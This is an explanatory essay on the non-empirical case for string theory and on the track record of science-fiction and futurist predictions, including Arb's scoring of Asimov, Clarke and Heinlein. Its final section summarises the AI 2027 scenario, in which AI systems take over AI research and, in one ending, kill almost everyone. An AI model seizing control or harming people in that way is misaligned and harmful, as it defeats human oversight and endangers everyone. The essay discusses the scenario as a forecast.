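His objection to the no-alternatives argument is more damaging. Any theory lacks alternatives if you make enough assumptions. String theorists say their theory has no alternatives, and supporters of a rival called loop quantum gravity say the same about theirs, because the two groups start from different assumptions. A failed search for alternatives is therefore evidence only to someone who accepts the assumptions that limited the search. The physicist Daniele Oriti suggests in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that careful scientists usually say only that their theory is the best of the alternatives, and that physicists should develop more competing theories. That seems sensible on Dawid's own account, because a failed search is weak evidence unless people have tried hard to find alternatives.

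The philosopher Tushar Menon argues that Dawid has to show more than a negligible increase in the theory's probability. If the initial chance that there are few rivals is only 10 per cent, and the other figures above stay the same, the theory's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.19. Menon claims that the increase becomes significant only if the starting probabilities are tuned implausibly. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replies that suitable values are reasonable in a field with a record of success. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* says that the proof can't persuade anyone who didn't already accept non-empirical evidence.

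Much therefore depends on the record, and its best example is the Higgs boson. Long before its discovery in 2012, most physicists were confident that something like it existed, partly because they had found no good alternative. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* that the Higgs was part of the Standard Model of particle physics, which had already passed many precise tests. The alternatives that did exist were more complicated and had no evidence behind them. On this view, the Higgs is a good example of testing through a wider theory, but it is little help in judging a theory with no tests at all.

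Rovelli lists things that string theorists expected and nobody has found, including black holes at the accelerator near Geneva and a new family of particles called supersymmetric partners. String theory is flexible enough to survive these failures. But since finding the particles would have raised its probability, not finding them must lower it. How much depends on how strongly the theory predicted them.

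### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The debate over string theory is unresolved. In the recent article *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that theories of quantum gravity are unlikely to be tested in the foreseeable future, and that decades of work have not come close to completing such a theory. He still thinks the arguments for string theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) reports that no existing version of the theory lets physicists derive observable consequences directly from its basic principles.

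The dispute has also spread to other subjects. Physicists have long expected a good theory not to need numbers finely adjusted for no apparent reason, which they call naturalness. According to *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), Dawid's arguments support only the part of this idea that already had good grounds. Superdeterminism is the proposal that particles were never independent of the settings of the instruments that measure them, which might explain some strange results in quantum physics. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) concludes that its supporters are far from able to claim that their theory has no alternatives, since unlike string theorists they have yet to show clearly what it would achieve.

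Astrobiologists face this question too. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) follows Carroll in arguing that Popper's criterion can't settle whether astrobiology is a science, and that a hypothesis can gain support from the successful theories it belongs to. This standard is looser than Ellis and Silk would allow, but it does little to support an isolated idea from a novel.

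Dawid notes that many string theorists now defend their work by saying the theory is worth pursuing, without claiming that it is probably right. Fischer distinguishes the question of whether a project is worth pursuing at all from whether it is more worth pursuing than its competitors. A physicist who wants to spend a few years on string theory, or on an idea from *Permutation City*, only has to answer the first question. One of Ellis and Silk's complaints is that physics departments give most of their jobs to string theorists, and a department that does this also has to answer the second.

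## How often the predictions of science fiction came true

Once the date of a forecast has passed, readers can compare the forecast with what happened. Readers could check a 1964 description of 2014 after fifty years, for example. Forecasts are therefore the best way to find out how well science fiction writers describe things that nobody has seen.

### Wells's bombs and Clarke's satellites

In 1914, thirty-one years before the bombing of Hiroshima, H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* described a war between countries armed with "atomic bombs". Wells dedicated the novel to *The Interpretation of Radium*, a 1909 book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that it owed long passages to Soddy's eleventh chapter. A May 1914 review in Scientific American, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, also traces the bomb to Soddy.

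Soddy knew that radium gives off energy for thousands of years. A gram releases this energy very slowly, but by the time it has all decayed, it has given off about as much as burning half a tonne of coal. Wells imagined a scientist who finds a way to speed up the decay. The bombs in his story have no more force than ordinary explosives, as the encyclopedia article *The World Set Free* notes, but they go on exploding for weeks.

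A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in less than a millionth of a second, through a process nobody knew about in 1914. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out. If two of them each split another nucleus, the number of nuclei splitting doubles at every step. After 80 steps, about 2⁸⁰ or 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei have split, which is nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. Wells had learned about the energy in atoms from Soddy and was right about it, but he had to make up how the bombs would work and got that wrong.

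Wells set the war in *The World Set Free* in 1956. In a later preface, he admitted that he was "rather a slow prophet", since the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years earlier than he had forecast. He said he dated events too late because he did not want to shock sceptical readers, and perhaps because he was hedging. In this novel, he had also delayed the war for the sake of the plot, to give his chemist time to release atomic energy.

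Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellites owe even more to technical knowledge, and he didn't introduce them in a story. He proposed them in "Extraterrestrial Relays", an article in the magazine *Wireless World* in October 1945. The higher a satellite's orbit, the longer it takes to go round. If it goes round the equator in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn, it stays above the same spot, and an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. Newton's theory gives the radius of that orbit as

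$$r = \left(\frac{GMT^2}{4\pi^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and T is the time the Earth takes to turn once, 86,164 seconds. The answer is about 42,160 kilometres from the Earth's centre. Clarke gave 42,000, and pointed out that three satellites could serve the whole globe.

*Writing the Future* (Reinert, 2013) attributes Clarke's success to his knowledge of the technology. NASA's *Arthur C. Clarke* describes him as an engineer, scientist and novelist, and he had worked on radar during the war. Herman Potočnik had already described a space station in the same orbit in 1928. Clarke got the orbit right because he could calculate it, but he expected his satellites to be space stations with crews. The first satellite to stay above one spot on the equator, in 1964, had no crew.

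### Why a list of hits proves little

The *Prediction* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists many other predictions that came true. Wells described tanks in 1903, and everyone in Robert Heinlein's *Space Cadet* (1948) has a pocket telephone. Nevil Shute, who had been an aeronautical engineer for many years, wrote a novel about metal fatigue in aircraft shortly before it caused several crashes. But according to the entry, the list "proves very little", because for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong.

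Some of the accurate predictions were probably luck. In Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist says that one grain of matter contains enough energy to raise a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles, which is about 3.2 trillion joules. Einstein's formula E = mc², published ten years later, gives 5.8 trillion joules for a grain, so Cromie was within a factor of two. But he wrote a year before anyone discovered radioactivity, and he had no measurements from which to estimate how much energy an atom holds.

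If 200 stories each have a 2 per cent chance of matching some later event by luck, about four will match, and the chance that none does is less than 2 per cent. Reinert thinks people who collect such matches commit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, many stories about the first Moon landing fail to mention that people on Earth would watch it on television. But Homer Eon Flint included this in a 1918 story, so fans can cite his story as a correct prediction. If the astronauts had left their camera on Earth, fans could have cited the other stories instead. In most early stories, private companies or inventors built the Moon rockets, and in one of Heinlein's novels teenage boys did much of the work. Writers of the time were also so interested in robots that they hardly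 noticed computers, and they failed to predict the transistor.

People tend to forget failed predictions, though Isaac Asimov liked to talk about one of his own. As Big Issue recounts, his story "Everest" predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain, and a magazine published it seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

Readers also interpret vague predictions generously. In 1964 Asimov wrote a newspaper article about an imaginary visit to the World's Fair of 2014. In 2014, according to Vice, NPR called his predictions "right on" and Business Insider called them "spot on", although he had predicted a leisure society run by robots. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* was more selective, and concluded that Asimov had found technology easier to predict than human nature.

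### Stories that cause what they describe

The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's *The World Set Free* in 1932. According to the encyclopedia article on the novel, a newspaper report annoyed him the next year because in it Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. A few days later, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 but kept it secret because the novel had shown him what atomic weapons might do.

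Wells therefore had some influence on the history he seemed to foretell, though probably not much. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying what neutrons do to uranium when they discovered in 1938 that its nuclei split, and other physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible.

When a story helps to cause an event, the resemblance between them isn't evidence of foresight, since a writer who knows no physics could still inspire a physicist. The encyclopedia suggests that the United States government could never have spent so much on space travel if science fiction hadn't made people want it. This may be true, but it is hard to test because we can't observe a United States without science fiction.

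A story can also influence only the name of an invention, which makes the story's prediction look more accurate than it was. Jack Cover named the Taser after a 1911 children's novel about Tom Swift and his electric rifle. Engineers call some remote-controlled mechanical hands "waldoes" after a 1942 story by Heinlein.

If a novel that warns of a disaster persuades people to prevent it, the novel will look like a failed prediction, even though its author may have understood the danger well.

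### Plots that entertain

Wells delayed his war partly to suit his plot, and other writers have similar reasons to depart from what they think will happen. In 1990 the physicist and novelist John Cramer listed several. A technology that is too powerful can spoil the suspense, and a future that is too strange can lose the reader. Novelists need to follow a few people, although thousands contribute to most real revolutions. They also find it hard to write characters much more intelligent than themselves, so they are likely to understate what greater intelligence could do.

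Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggests that people whose sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He points out that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, since that wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yet he thinks it may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robots. He suggests that people who suspect themselves of this bias should give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

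That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how large the correction should be. A scenario's dullness is also no reason to expect it to happen. People whose estimates didn't come from films have nothing to correct.

### The record of the Big Three

A fair test has to count the predictions that failed. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reported an attempt at this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to know whether people should take long-range forecasts seriously, particularly forecasts about AI. He needed forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and commissioned a small research firm, Arb Research, to score their predictions.

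Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three authors' non-fiction, including interviews. Its researchers searched these for predictions and, with contractors, marked each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

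Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Each hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out ambiguous predictions and near misses. The last column below shows how the rates change if those count as failures.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate with the ambiguous as failures |
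|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

These rates mean little unless we consider how hard the predictions were. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel, but nearly everyone else expected the same. He also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was sure to be right.

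Among the predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. If well-informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 10 per cent chance, Asimov should have got about two right, so ten would be impressive. But nobody recorded such estimates, and the scorers had to guess the difficulty decades later, when they already knew the outcomes.

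Asimov correctly forecast that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would use their telephone screens to read documents and books. He was wrong that cars would travel a foot or two above the ground. Counting only his dated, difficult predictions about technology, he got five right and one wrong. Someone with an even chance of being right on each would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time, so the score is less remarkable than it sounds. Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 that factories might be using fusion power to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century.

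Karnofsky judged the predictive record of science fiction's Big 3 "fine", with Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls their predictions neither great nor terrible.

### How strictly to score

Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarises a long review from September 2022 in which the software engineer Dan Luu disagrees, arguing that the record of futurists is quite bad overall. Luu scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and read each prediction strictly. Several were too vague to score. Among futurists with enough definite predictions, Patrick Dixon did best with 10 per cent right, followed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku with 3 per cent.

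Luu objects that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. The last column of the table counts every ambiguous prediction as a failure, and the science fiction authors still do much better than Luu's futurists. A harder objection to answer is that Arb marked some statements as right that could hardly have been wrong, such as a remark that something "may well" happen.

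Some of Arb's other marks are also open to question. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The scorers took him to mean travel for the masses and marked this wrong, although the first satellite flew in 1957 and the first person reached space in 1961. They accepted his forecast that a giant radar network with an electronic brain would control all aircraft, which seems generous, since human controllers still direct air traffic.

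The same disagreement affects Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, which volunteers had rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky compared the two favourable ratings with the two unfavourable ones, found almost three unfavourable ratings for each favourable one, and judged Kurzweil's overall record to be between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 averaged closest to "true". Someone who wants a rough idea of where technology is going might prefer Karnofsky's method, but anyone who plans to act on a particular prediction needs something more like Luu's.

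Professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener got about 45 per cent of their forecasts for the year 2000 right. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser thinks they were 90 to 95 per cent confident in them, in which case at most about one in ten should have been wrong. Karnofsky replies that they were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He may be correct, but a reader who relied on their confidence would have planned badly.

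The results also depend heavily on the scorer. Spicer's later *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models matched ten of Arb's fourteen predictions and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Their scores were generally harsher than Arb's until Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer to his, so the agreement would presumably have been lower without that adjustment.

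Luu also looked for people who had forecast well and found that they tended to know their subjects in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s how important web browsers would become. Luu chose these examples from memory because they had succeeded, so they don't show how often experts are right. Clarke, who understood orbits, and Shute, who understood aircraft, fit the same pattern.

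### Essays and stories

Arb deliberately left out fiction, so its scores measure how well three novelists predicted the future when speaking for themselves. For example, Clarke said in a 1964 television interview that he was perfectly serious in suggesting that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients far away. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove a gall bladder from a patient in Strasbourg.

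A novelist who sets an event in 2014 is not claiming that it will happen then. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* quotes Ursula Le Guin's statement that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive". Locus (2009) reports that science fiction writers keep explaining that they are only exploring possible futures. George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a warning, so he was not wrong when its events had not happened by the end of 1984.

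To score stories as they score essays, researchers would have to decide which events the author seriously expected. If they counted every event, hit rates would be very low, because plots contain many details that nobody expected to come true. If they counted only the events that now look like predictions, they would be selecting successes after the fact. The Big Three's hit rates of 32 to 47 per cent therefore do not show how often the events in their novels came true.

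### Forecasts written as stories

Some forecasters write stories as predictions. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills almost everyone. The authors presented the scenario as their best guess, and hoped that writing out each step would reveal questions they had overlooked and give others something definite to check. They also published probability estimates spread over many years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for the main breakthroughs, but their median estimates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. These estimates express uncertainty that a plot can't, but the whole story is still much less probable than any one of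 its events, because all of them have to happen.

Critics questioned the dates as well as the plot. A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that in one of the models behind the dates, the length of task an AI could complete kept doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10, a first doubling of five months would make the task length infinite within 50 months, however short the tasks were at the start. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model. Early in 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the events in the scenario were on schedule. The grades don't cover its most dramatic events, which take place in 2027 and later.
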